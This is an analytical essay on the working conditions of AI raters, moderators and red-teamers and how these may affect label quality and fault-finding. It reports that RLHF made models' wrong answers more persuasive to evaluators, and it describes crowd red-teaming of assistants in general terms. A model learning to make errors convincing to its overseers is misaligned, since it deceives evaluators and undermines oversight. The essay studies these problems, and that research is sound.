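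Wen and colleagues had people judge answers each model gave before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. On QuALITY, evaluators approved 41.0 per cent of wrong answers from before RLHF and 65.1 per cent of those from after it, so they did worse than chance on the later wrong answers. On APPS, the approval rate for wrong answers rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The abstract gives these increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points as plain percentages.

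Evaluators on QuALITY had good reason to try. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes per decision, and they generally used the full three minutes. This is some of the best evidence that good pay and motivated raters are not enough when the task is hard and the time is short.

Everyone judging a given task in the study by Wen and colleagues had the same time limit, so the increase in false approvals came from the change in the model and doesn't show how much harm the deadline did. To measure that, the researchers would have needed another group with more time, say half an hour for each passage. People without a time limit did produce the correct answers for QuALITY, but they aren't a fair comparison, because the dataset combined the answers of three to five of them and they saw no misleading argument. Wen and colleagues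 recommend studying evaluators of different abilities, and describe their time limits as decent but not generous.

Another result suggests that haste is not the main cause of misleading models. One version of the reading model used a reward model trained on labels from an earlier study, which had told people to do their best and set no time limit. Another used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous members of the public compare two models' answers, often after a minute or so, according to Wen and colleagues. False approvals rose by 24.1 points with the unhurried labels and 23.5 points with the Arena votes. If hurried labels were the main cause, the increase should have been much larger with the Arena votes. The two sets of labels differed in many other ways, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a developer could give its raters all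 the time they wanted and still train a model to produce persuasive errors.

An experiment by Beck and colleagues gives better evidence that time affects judgement, although it set no deadline. Participants had to say whether each emissions figure was right. Half of them, chosen at random, also had to supply the correct number whenever they said a figure was wrong. This small amount of extra work made people less likely to call a figure wrong, so they missed more errors. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. In safety work, though, approving instructions for making a poison is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless answer, which makes a chatbot slightly more cautious.

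Many annotation jobs give raters an incentive to approve answers. Approving an answer takes a moment, while showing that it is wrong may take a search, a second source and a written explanation. A rater who has a fixed time per task, or who earns nothing for a task that runs over, risks running out of time or losing her pay each time she documents an error. The communications specialist who lost her pay whenever she exceeded the limit was in this position. Under such a system, errors can get through even when raters are not lazy.

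Records of how long annotators take don't show what would happen if an employer gave everybody more time, because a slow annotator might be careful or confused. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total time participants spent and their accuracy. After adjusting for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, they found that slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also raised more false alarms. Employers also can't force people to use extra time. The Mechanical Turk workers whom Huang and colleagues surveyed said that when a task has a minimum time, they often do something else until it is up.

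### What raters look at when they judge quickly

Haste plausibly makes ratings worse because people with no time to check whether an answer is true judge it by things they can see at a glance, such as its length, confidence or wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF don't record real preferences, and mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements. They don't test the effect of time pressure, but they do show that ratings can be very unstable. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and a chatbot says hello back, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored two differently phrased requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls at 100 and 0 for harmfulness.

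Many raters showed such swings. In PRISM, one of the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical items they rated. In the other, PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. So inconsistency, whatever its cause, can make safety labels more permissive as well as noisier. But Ghafouri and colleagues had no information about how rushed the annotators were, and inconsistency persisted among those who had passed attention checks. Deadlines may add to it, but their data don't show by how much.

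A recent study of lawyers complicates the story further, because the quicker method worked better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by telling it how thorough, precise and well-reasoned to be. For some tasks, 51 practising lawyers scored each answer against a detailed rubric written by legal experts. For others, they picked the better of two answers. Comparing took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring with the rubric took 4.73. When comparing, lawyers chose the answer designed to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, while the rubric scores put the pair in the intended order only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

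This shows that minutes per task are a poor measure of quality when the tasks differ. It doesn't show that rushing is harmless, since the lawyers could take up to 20 minutes for each judgement and were fast because the question was simple. The result also complicates the lesson of the doorways, because here the long list of explicit criteria did worse than a simple question put to people who knew the subject. Laux and colleagues had expected something like this, and suggested that experts might do better with a standard that leaves room for their expertise.

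In nearly every pair, the better answer was also the longer one, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the lawyers were responding to length. They had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the best ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of these altered pairs. These lawyers had preferred the best answer 70.3 per cent of the time before the change, but preferred it only 43.7 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. Some of that may be reasonable, because a longer legal analysis can contain more useful material, and the rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers. But the lawyers still seem to have used length as a shortcut, even though they were qualified and under no great pressure. If so, better working conditions would reduce this kind of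 error but not eliminate it.

### Raters for Google

Experiments on doorways and emissions tables can show that a condition affects people's work, but not what happens inside the companies that train large models. Outsiders mostly depend on journalists and on workers willing to talk to learn about that.

The best-documented case is GlobalLogic. In September 2025 Varsha Bansal described the work of its raters in the Guardian. One rater said that the time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate a response of about 500 words. Another had to finish each task within ten minutes. They worried that the work was becoming less reliable. Some raters also had to work on subjects they knew little about, including one who remembered having to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

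Charles Rollet reported a related change for TechCrunch in December 2024. GlobalLogic's raters had been able to skip a question if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer, for instance in coding or mathematics. Under new guidelines, they could no longer skip such questions and had to rate the parts they understood, adding a note that they didn't know the field. The instruction is quite clear, but it requires people to give a rating when they have good reason not to. The note would help only if somebody later used it to discount the rating, and it isn't clear from the reporting whether anybody did.

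Google told both reporters that raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms or models, and that together they are one of many pieces of information it uses to measure how well its systems work. It also told TechCrunch that raters comment on style and format as well as content. If Google's account is accurate, it weakens the quality version of the objection in this case, because a rushed judgement about chemotherapy would not go straight into a reward model. But a company that uses the ratings to decide whether a system works well could still release a faulty one because tired raters had passed its answers. Google also ruled out only a direct effect, so the measurements could still influence later training in ways that only Google knows.

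The other case concerns work that Scale AI did for Google. In June 2025, Sam Blum reported in Inc., citing internal documents, that a project meant for experts had struggled with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text. Scale AI disputed the article and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before work reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because contributors could have submitted spam that Scale AI then removed. The documents do not establish how much spam got past the safeguards.

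Annotators don't have to be exploited to submit spam. Some contributors may have been squeezed by low rates, while others may have been frauds attracted by good ones, as Huang and colleagues would predict. Spam pays only if the workforce is large, remote and barely known to the supplier, and the reward for finished tasks is hard to take back. Longer contracts and closer contact with annotators might reduce spam. Stricter monitoring might too, but it could make the job worse.

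Chatbots strengthen the temptation to cut corners. If a task pays 50 cents and takes six minutes to do properly, a worker earns $5 an hour. If a chatbot lets her finish in two minutes, she earns $15 an hour. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of the text that between 33 and 46 per cent had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is easier to hand over to a chatbot than choosing between two answers on a screen. But raters and rubric writers who are paid by the task have the same reason to use one.

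When annotators do this, the developer pays for a human judgement and unknowingly gets a model's. If the chatbot misses the same errors as the model in training, the check will miss them too. Even a worker who only uses a chatbot for a first opinion may be swayed by it. In the emissions experiment, participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more of its wrong figures than sceptics did. If a supplier pays so little per task that only chatbot users can earn a decent wage, the sceptics may also leave.

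Reports like these can prove that something happened, which is enough to refute a developer who claims that only qualified people judge specialised answers or that contributors never submit junk. They can't show how often it happens, because reporters hear from workers who are unhappy enough to talk and receive documents that somebody thought worth leaking. They also can't show that a working condition caused a bad rating. No outsider has compared the labels that GlobalLogic's raters produced in 30 minutes with those they produced in 15, and a second rater or a later check may have caught most of the extra mistakes.

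A supplier could test quite cheaply whether time limits affect how many errors raters miss, by giving the same set of answers, some with planted errors, to raters with different limits. Existing data can't replace this test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets often record when a rater made a judgement but usually not how long she had been working, how heavy her workload was or whether she had taken a break. They suspect that conditions shared by a whole workforce could push its ratings in the same direction, so that raters would agree and still be wrong. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, the usual quality check, agreement between raters, could miss the effects of a deadline that applies to all of them.

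## Distress and the judgement of raters

Some annotators spend their shifts reading about torture or child abuse. This material may harm them, and the harm may make their labels less accurate, but evidence of harm isn't evidence of worse labels. A labeller could have nightmares for years and still have marked every passage correctly. Psychologists have studied the harm with some care, but hardly anyone has studied whether it affects the labels.

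### What the material does to people

Critics of the industry most often cite the case of the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI, which Billy Perrigo described in Time in January 2023. In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama for labels that would teach a filter to recognise sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers in Nairobi read and sorted passages of about 100 to more than 1,000 words, and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the same project, later told the Guardian that he had begun to avoid people and to imagine the worst of those around him, and that his wife had left him.

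The companies disputed parts of this. Workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and could see licensed therapists, alone or in groups, at any time. The workers said these sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep working. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

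Perrigo investigated how the job affected workers and had no way to check whether their labels were right. The best evidence on the prevalence of such injuries concerns content moderators, who do similar work on social media posts.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, they spent three hours a day on distressing content and had about 13 unwanted memories of it in a fortnight. On standard questionnaires, 26 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 per cent above the cut-off for probable depression.

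Questionnaires pick up a lot of distress that a clinician wouldn't diagnose, so the researchers also interviewed a smaller Seattle-area group of 19 moderators and 26 comparison workers of similar age, education and income, who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Five moderators probably had PTSD according to the questionnaire, but only one did according to the interview. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and none of the comparison workers did. Gauthier and colleagues express this as an eightfold risk, but a ratio means little when one group has no cases and the other has three. Their largest difference, in the severity of PTSD symptoms, also needs careful interpretation because interviewers rated those symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. That included all the moderators but only one comparison worker, and the other 25 seem to have counted as zero.

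Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 others. But nobody assessed them before they started the job, and people with a history of depression may be more likely to take such work or to stay in it.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) has a better sample for estimating how common distress is, because 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company answered the survey. About 24 per cent had moderate to severe distress, compared with 17 per cent of students in an earlier study, a smaller gap than press coverage of moderators would suggest. But the moderators' average score was more than twice that of the general population. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it less often. This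 makes it more likely that the material causes the distress, although moderators who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing. Half of those who had moved from customer support said moderation had improved their wellbeing.

Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and hours of exposure. They suspect that employers' caps on exposure left too little variation to detect one. In their data, moderators who thought their workplace took wellness seriously were less depressed, so conditions other than the content may matter too.

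The most reassuring results come from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs content moderators. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), written by TaskUs employees, covers 311 of the company's moderators who were taking part in a resilience programme during paid hours. Average secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from other people's suffering) barely changed, from 21.1 on a scale of 10 to 50 in the first months to 21.2 about a year later. However, TaskUs screens applicants for vulnerability, and every participant was offered the programme. Only 131 people supplied data at the last point, and they had started out slightly less stressed than the full group. The result could therefore reflect a good programme, good screening, or the worst-affected people dropping out.

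I conclude that the work harms some people, and that a diagnosable disorder is probably much less common than questionnaire scores imply. Applying this to AI safety labellers is a further inference, because their conditions differ. Moderators often watch real events, while the Sama workers mostly read text, but some American moderators earn over $90,000 a year, which nobody at Sama did. The closest evidence is *AURA* (2024), a study of people who moderate content or test AI models. Its participants reported intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, and those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that red-teamers have the added burden of provoking the material themselves.

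### Whether it changes what they mark

Nobody appears to have tested whether distress changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who have every reason to cite such a test, wrote in September 2026 that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They rely on studies of moderators and safety labellers, which measured how people felt rather than how they labelled.

In her thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and tiredness. She simulated the annotators and assumed that fatigue would lower their performance by 2 or 4 per cent. The system reduced the number of errors, which shows that it works if fatigue has that effect, but isn't evidence that fatigue does.

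Some annotators think their emotional state affects their work. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people labelling misogynistic tweets, one worker said that on a day when everyone seemed too sensitive, they might mark a borderline tweet as not hate speech. Another had to leave the computer about every half hour when labelling hate speech, but not during other tasks. These accounts are plausible for borderline cases, but they don't show how often mood decides a label, or whether many workers' moods would shift labels in the same direction.

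The evidence that exposure to material can shift judgement is better than the evidence that distress about it can. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) showed 199 TaskUs moderators 16 headlines about COVID-19 and asked how interesting they were. After another task, the moderators judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 45.3 per cent of the new headlines as true and 48.5 per cent of the ones they had already seen, and familiarity made both true and false headlines seem truer.

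In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, this effect disappeared for false headlines among those who had judged accuracy, rather than interest, the first time. Warnings seem to do less. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that telling people some statements might be false made no significant difference.

This could matter for raters because everyone on a project reads answers from the same model. If the model keeps making the same false claim, they may all gradually become more willing to accept it. Raters who are asked only which answer is better may also be more like the moderators who judged interest than those who judged accuracy. But the headlines were not traumatic, and the shift was about three percentage points. If something similar happens in preference rating, the remedy is to ask raters a different question, and counselling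 wouldn't help.

*Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* describes an experiment in which people exposed to hate speech became less able to take another person's perspective, even when that person belonged to their own group. A labeller affected in this way might underrate how much a passage would hurt someone, but this is a guess, since the participants weren't labelling anything.

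More general psychology research gives some support to the idea that moods affect judgements, but less than it once seemed to. In a famous 1983 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported being more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their feelings to judge things, and often mistake a feeling with another cause for a reaction to what they are judging. On this theory, a rater upset by one task might mark down the next answer. However, in nine tests of the theory in 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues found much weaker effects or none.

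If trauma affects labelling, the symptoms of PTSD suggest it could cause different kinds of error. Someone on constant alert for danger may flag harmless text. Someone who avoids reminders of what they have seen may skim a passage and miss the worst line. Someone who can't concentrate may make more mistakes of every kind. A workforce could include all three, in which case some of their errors would cancel out.

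### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the errors might not cancel out. They define a rater's state as her current feelings, attention and ability to regulate herself. A "rater state shift" is a lasting, systematic change in that state, caused by working conditions and other pressures around the work. It becomes a "rater state confound" when a recorded preference reflects her state instead of a stable judgement about the two answers. "Correlated rater state bias" results when a whole workforce shifts together.

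Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. A rater may carry over the effects of an earlier job, such as a month spent labelling abuse, when her supplier moves her to comparing chatbot answers. Rating itself may also cause strain, because some of the conversations that raters compare are about suicide, violence or abuse. Carry-over should make a rater's choices depend on her earlier assignments, while direct exposure should make them drift during a session as she works through more disturbing prompts.

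Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will tend to reward answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation, and that a model trained on their choices will learn to give such answers. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". For example, a user might write that her brother has died and she can't see the point of anything. On their hypothesis, strained raters would tend to prefer an answer that tells her at length that everything she feels makes sense over one that acknowledges her grief, asks whether she is safe and suggests somebody to call. The prediction rests partly on attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people seek comfort from others when they are afraid.

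I find this part of the argument the least convincing. A frightened person may well want comfort, but a rater is choosing an answer for somebody else. An exhausted or numb rater might find the long, warm reply irritating and prefer the brisk one. Raters may also like validation when they aren't under strain, and earlier research has found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views. Still, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk deserve credit for predicting a specific direction, which makes their claim falsifiable.

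Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the longer raters have been exposed to disturbing content, the more they will favour unconditional validation. Only companies have the records to test this. Their other four predictions are about models. An affected model should show the pattern strongly when users are grieving or lonely and hardly at all when they ask for facts. Models trained by workforces under different conditions should differ most on distressing topics. On such topics, an affected model should validate people much more than it redirects them towards help, and it should be less likely to fall back on a stock refusal when a user hints at suicide. But as they acknowledge, a company could produce all of this on purpose by designing a warm chatbot.

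They propose an audit that outsiders can carry out. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. Software then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user and how much of it directs the user to help. For comparison, the auditors would collect human replies from peer-support forums, although people there are often very validating too.

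A planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. It can't provide evidence about distressed raters, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot would only check whether their measures work. So far they have a hypothesis and a plan, but they haven't measured any effect of distress on labels or models. They use formulas with illustrative numbers to show how a shift in labels could pass into a model.

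They say the hypothesis would lose support if a company's data showed that raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines, or that individual raters didn't drift within a session. These tests are sensible, but they only detect change. If a whole workforce were under strain from its first day to its last, its labels could be stable but still biased, and only a comparison with unstrained people would reveal the bias.

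Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that induce stress, which raise an ethical problem because some participants might relive earlier trauma. A supplier whose workers already do both safety labelling and answer comparisons could avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning them to compare the same pairs of answers either before or after the day's labelling. Nobody would read anything that wasn't already part of the job. Such a trial would miss damage that builds up over months, but it would provide the first direct measurement of carry-over from labelling to comparisons.

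### Whether experience makes better judges

People who know harmful material well may also be better at recognising it. Hate speech changes quickly and often relies on coded phrases, so a labeller who has read thousands of examples may catch a phrase that a newcomer would miss. People who have been targets of abuse may also see harm that others overlook. The *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech* found that victims of online hate were more aware of the damage it does to society, though they did not label anything in the study.

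Exposure might sharpen judgement even in people who haven't been targets. Participants in *AURA* became more sensitive to harmful content in daily life, whereas the research on numbing would predict the opposite. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* likewise predicted that exposure to hateful posts would make people less tolerant of such speech, especially when they had to judge it, because judging draws attention to the harm.

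The experiments by Lin and colleagues allow a rough check on whether moderators judge accuracy better than other people. In the first experiment, moderators told true headlines from false ones much better than the public in India and somewhat better than the public in the Philippines. In the second, they did about as well as the Philippine public. These results don't settle much, because moderators may differ from the public in many other ways, and spotting a false claim about a virus is a different skill from recognising abuse.

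Experience and distress are hard to separate because annotators acquire both by reading the same material. If a supplier's veterans labelled more accurately than its recruits, the veterans may be doing so despite their symptoms, and better support could then improve their work further and keep them in the job. But the symptoms might also explain some of the improvement, since someone who sees danger everywhere will miss less of it. A developer that cared only about catching harmful text would then have a reason to leave the symptoms untreated. I therefore think it is a mistake to base the case for protecting annotators on the quality of their labels. Nobody yet knows whether distress makes the labels worse, and the developer has a duty to protect annotators either way.

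## Red-teaming as skilled and disturbing work

Agreement between workers, the usual quality check for labels, can't detect the most serious error in red-teaming, which is missing a fault that the model's users later find. When a rater mislabels an answer, a second rater who judges it may disagree. But when a red-teamer tries for an hour to make a model misbehave and fails, her record usually looks the same whether the model was sound or she was looking in the wrong place. If five colleagues also fail, their results agree with hers even if they all missed the same fault.

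### The arithmetic of missed faults

Suppose a model has a rare fault, and each tester who spends a day on the model finds it with probability p. If n testers search independently, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 testers and a p of 5 per cent, that is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

If the testers are tired and p falls to 3 per cent, all 50 will miss the fault 22 per cent of the time. The developer would need about 84 tired testers to do as well as 50 fresh ones. Fatigue affects the result less when a fault is very easy or very hard to find. Fifty people will almost certainly find a fault that each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing, even if fatigue cuts that chance to 12 per cent. If the chance is one in a thousand, 50 fresh testers will miss the fault 95 per cent of the time and tired ones 97 per cent, so the developer mainly needs more testers or different ones.

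The formula assumes that testers search independently, but pay can lead them to search in the same places. The Outlier worker who earned nothing for failed attempts had a good reason to stick to weaknesses she knew. If 40 of the 50 testers do this, only ten might find the rare fault, and the chance of missing it rises from 8 to 60 per cent, although everyone is as alert and skilled as before. Fatigue would have to reduce p from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent to have the same effect.

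Shared instructions can be worse still, because they may steer the whole team away from a fault. If the probability of this is q, and each of n testers otherwise has an independent chance p of finding the fault, the chance that they all miss it is q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. With invented values of 30 per cent for q and 5 per cent for p, 50 testers miss it 35 per cent of the time, and 500 still miss it 30 per cent of the time. A developer can make up for tired testers by hiring more of them, but extra testers who follow the same instructions won't find a fault that those instructions steer them away from.

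Comparing two teams' findings is also an unreliable way to estimate how many faults a model has. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next, and a developer could do the same with faults. If two teams find 20 faults each and have ten in common, the estimated total is 40, of which they have found 30. But if shared instructions led both teams to test the same things, they might have 16 in common. The estimate would then be 25, of which they had found 24, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the search was nearly finished. A better check is to plant known faults in a copy of the model and count how many the testers find, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

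### Anthropic's crowd of testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early exercise, which shows how uneven a crowd's search can be. The work was done at Anthropic on models that are now long out of date. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The testers talked to an AI assistant and tried to get harmful replies from it, mostly on topics they chose themselves. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. They were therefore also producing preference labels, and Anthropic used many of these to train a reward model.

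Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers found that people could complete at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork testers got $20 an hour. This was much more than the Sama labellers in Nairobi received.

The crowd of 324 people made 38,961 attempts, but about 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of those attempts. Some testers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the busiest testers or differences in skill had distorted their comparison of several models, and found that the main results held. But this doesn't show that the crowd covered every kind of fault, which is less certain when so few people did most of the searching.

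When Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. None of the crowdworkers had tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. The researchers could have suggested this kind of attack in the instructions, but they kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. They say they don't know the right balance between guidance and openness.

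Some testers also reused a single template repeatedly with different words, which produced many attempts but little information. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. Their explanation is plausible, and the example of the 40 crowded testers assumes the same behaviour, but they infer it from how the workers were paid rather than from an experiment that varied the pay.

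Even when testers got a harmful reply, people often disagreed about how harmful it was. Three reviewers rated how far the tester had succeeded in a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Based on surveys and informal feedback, Ganguli and colleagues write that testers enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. However, their detailed survey results come from the reviewers, who read finished conversations and did not have to elicit harmful replies. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 responses. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for feeling ashamed and 1.73 for feeling attentive. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, could preview a conversation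 and skip it, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. The survey suggests that people can tolerate disturbing material under good conditions, at least if they choose to stay in the job, but it is poor evidence about red-teamers on piece rates.

Anthropic also encouraged its testers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and to avoid topics they found upsetting. This is a sensible protection, but a developer that needs to know how its model handles child abuse can't let every tester avoid the subject.

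### Having to imagine and act out harm

Like red-teamers, content moderators see disturbing material, and some develop lasting symptoms. But a red-teamer must also think like the person who wants the material. She may have to study how white supremacists write, ask the model for something they would want, judge how harmful the result is, and try to get something worse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor" and argues that taking part in an imagined harm may cause guilt and shame that seeing it would not.

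The paper compares red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and draws on research about people who cause harm as part of their job, but it contains no new data on red-teamers. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. But a red-teamer knows that nobody is being hurt, so the comparison with killing is weak.

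A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a woman they knew was computer-generated. They still showed physical signs of stress, though less when they couldn't see or hear her and communicated only by text, as many red-teamers do. The experiment makes it plausible that simulated harm can be stressful at the time, but it doesn't show whether it causes lasting injury.

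Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the short-term effect of red-teaming on testers. They recruited 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are often stereotyped as less able. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype. Distress and negative feelings rose, with effect sizes of about 1, which psychologists consider large. Participants also thought others viewed their group less positively than before, though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

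The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from a demanding task or from being asked about distress twice. The material also concerned the participants' own lives, which probably made it more painful than most red-teaming. On the other hand, the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and they provided a meditation break, a debriefing and access to counselling. Nobody reported lasting distress, and many participants valued the chance to protect other people from biased systems.

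*AURA* surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming for work, often along with moderation or labelling. The red-teamers dealt with content for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the full sample did so for 30 to 40 hours. Some red-teamers nevertheless described moral injury, meaning distress at having acted against their own values. They could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful material.

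The researchers later presented their findings at workshops with 14 people, who found moral injury among the least convincing of the problems. But only one participant described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops mainly reflect the views of moderators and labellers. The claim that red-teaming causes a distinctive kind of moral injury is reasonable, but only a handful of accounts support it so far.

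### Protection and the people who need it

*When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends that red-teamers adopt routines like those actors use to leave a character behind after a performance. They could use a separate account for the work, talk afterwards with other testers about how it felt, and remind themselves that they are not the malicious user they play. Employers could vary people's assignments, pay former testers to support current ones, and tell testers which safety features resulted from their work. *AURA* recommends honest job descriptions, training that continues after the first week, and a career path. Nobody has yet tested how well these measures work for red-teamers.

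Some protections for testers could also narrow the search for faults. One person interviewed for *AURA* found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because they hadn't had to invent the prompts themselves. But if a whole team uses the same list, it will test only what the list's author thought of. Varying people's assignments doesn't have this drawback and might bring fresh ideas to each topic. A developer should therefore check how each protection affects the search, rather than assume that what is kinder to testers will also find more faults.

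Whether testers get any protection depends on who employs them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce of company employees, outside experts, contractors, security firms and volunteers. The essay draws on earlier research and isn't an empirical study. All four authors worked at Microsoft, though they say they used no internal information. They expect developers to outsource more of the work, as social media companies did with moderation, and this would leave testers with less security and fewer legal protections.

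Employees have steadier jobs, but they may not be free to refuse an assignment or complain in public. Outside experts sometimes receive software credits or prestige instead of money. Support can also be offered but reach few people. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were not open to staff from outside suppliers. At a 2023 hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers tested chatbots. Nobody used the therapists on call, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may need help without asking for it.

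Red-teamers with secure jobs can still search too narrowly. Early social media companies relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and Gillespie and colleagues argue that those engineers often underestimated the abuse of women and minorities. A team of well-paid, rested employees with similar backgrounds could likewise all miss the same fault. In the South Korean study, a participant who had worked as a private tutor based a test on how parents choose tutors, which an engineer in California would be unlikely to think of.

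### Whether conditions affect what testers find

No published study appears to have measured whether better pay, more rest or less distress leads red-teamers to miss fewer faults. *When Testing AI Tests Us* gives two reasons to expect a link. Uncontrollable stress can make people less creative, and war photographers who haven't recovered from trauma may get stuck on one narrow part of a story. The paper presents the effect on red-teaming as a question for future research.

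The closest evidence, from Kim and colleagues, is mixed. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful and improved noticeably after their first success, even though the session left them more distressed. So distress didn't prevent them from finding faults. But they also tended to reuse whatever had worked, changing only the details. Distress might encourage this by making people less willing to experiment, though the study can't show whether it did. Fourteen of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short, but the researchers didn't give anyone longer to see what else they would find.

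*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of instructions more directly, though with a language model in place of human testers. The researchers produced 45 versions of instructions written for five real exercises with human testers. A model followed each version, making 22,500 attempts in all against five models, including a copy of itself, and a separate model judged which attempts succeeded. About 22 per cent of attempts succeeded when the instructions included examples, compared with 14 per cent when they didn't. The success rate was 15 per cent when the instructions defined harm explicitly, compared with 19 per cent when they left it undefined.

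In the experiment on wheelchair access, by contrast, detailed rules made people's labels more accurate. This may be because labelling requires people to apply a definition, whereas red-teaming requires them to think of cases that its author may have missed. Feffer and colleagues suggest instead that a formal definition may trigger a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which wouldn't apply to a human tester. The original instructions with definitions may also have differed from those without them in other ways that could explain the result.

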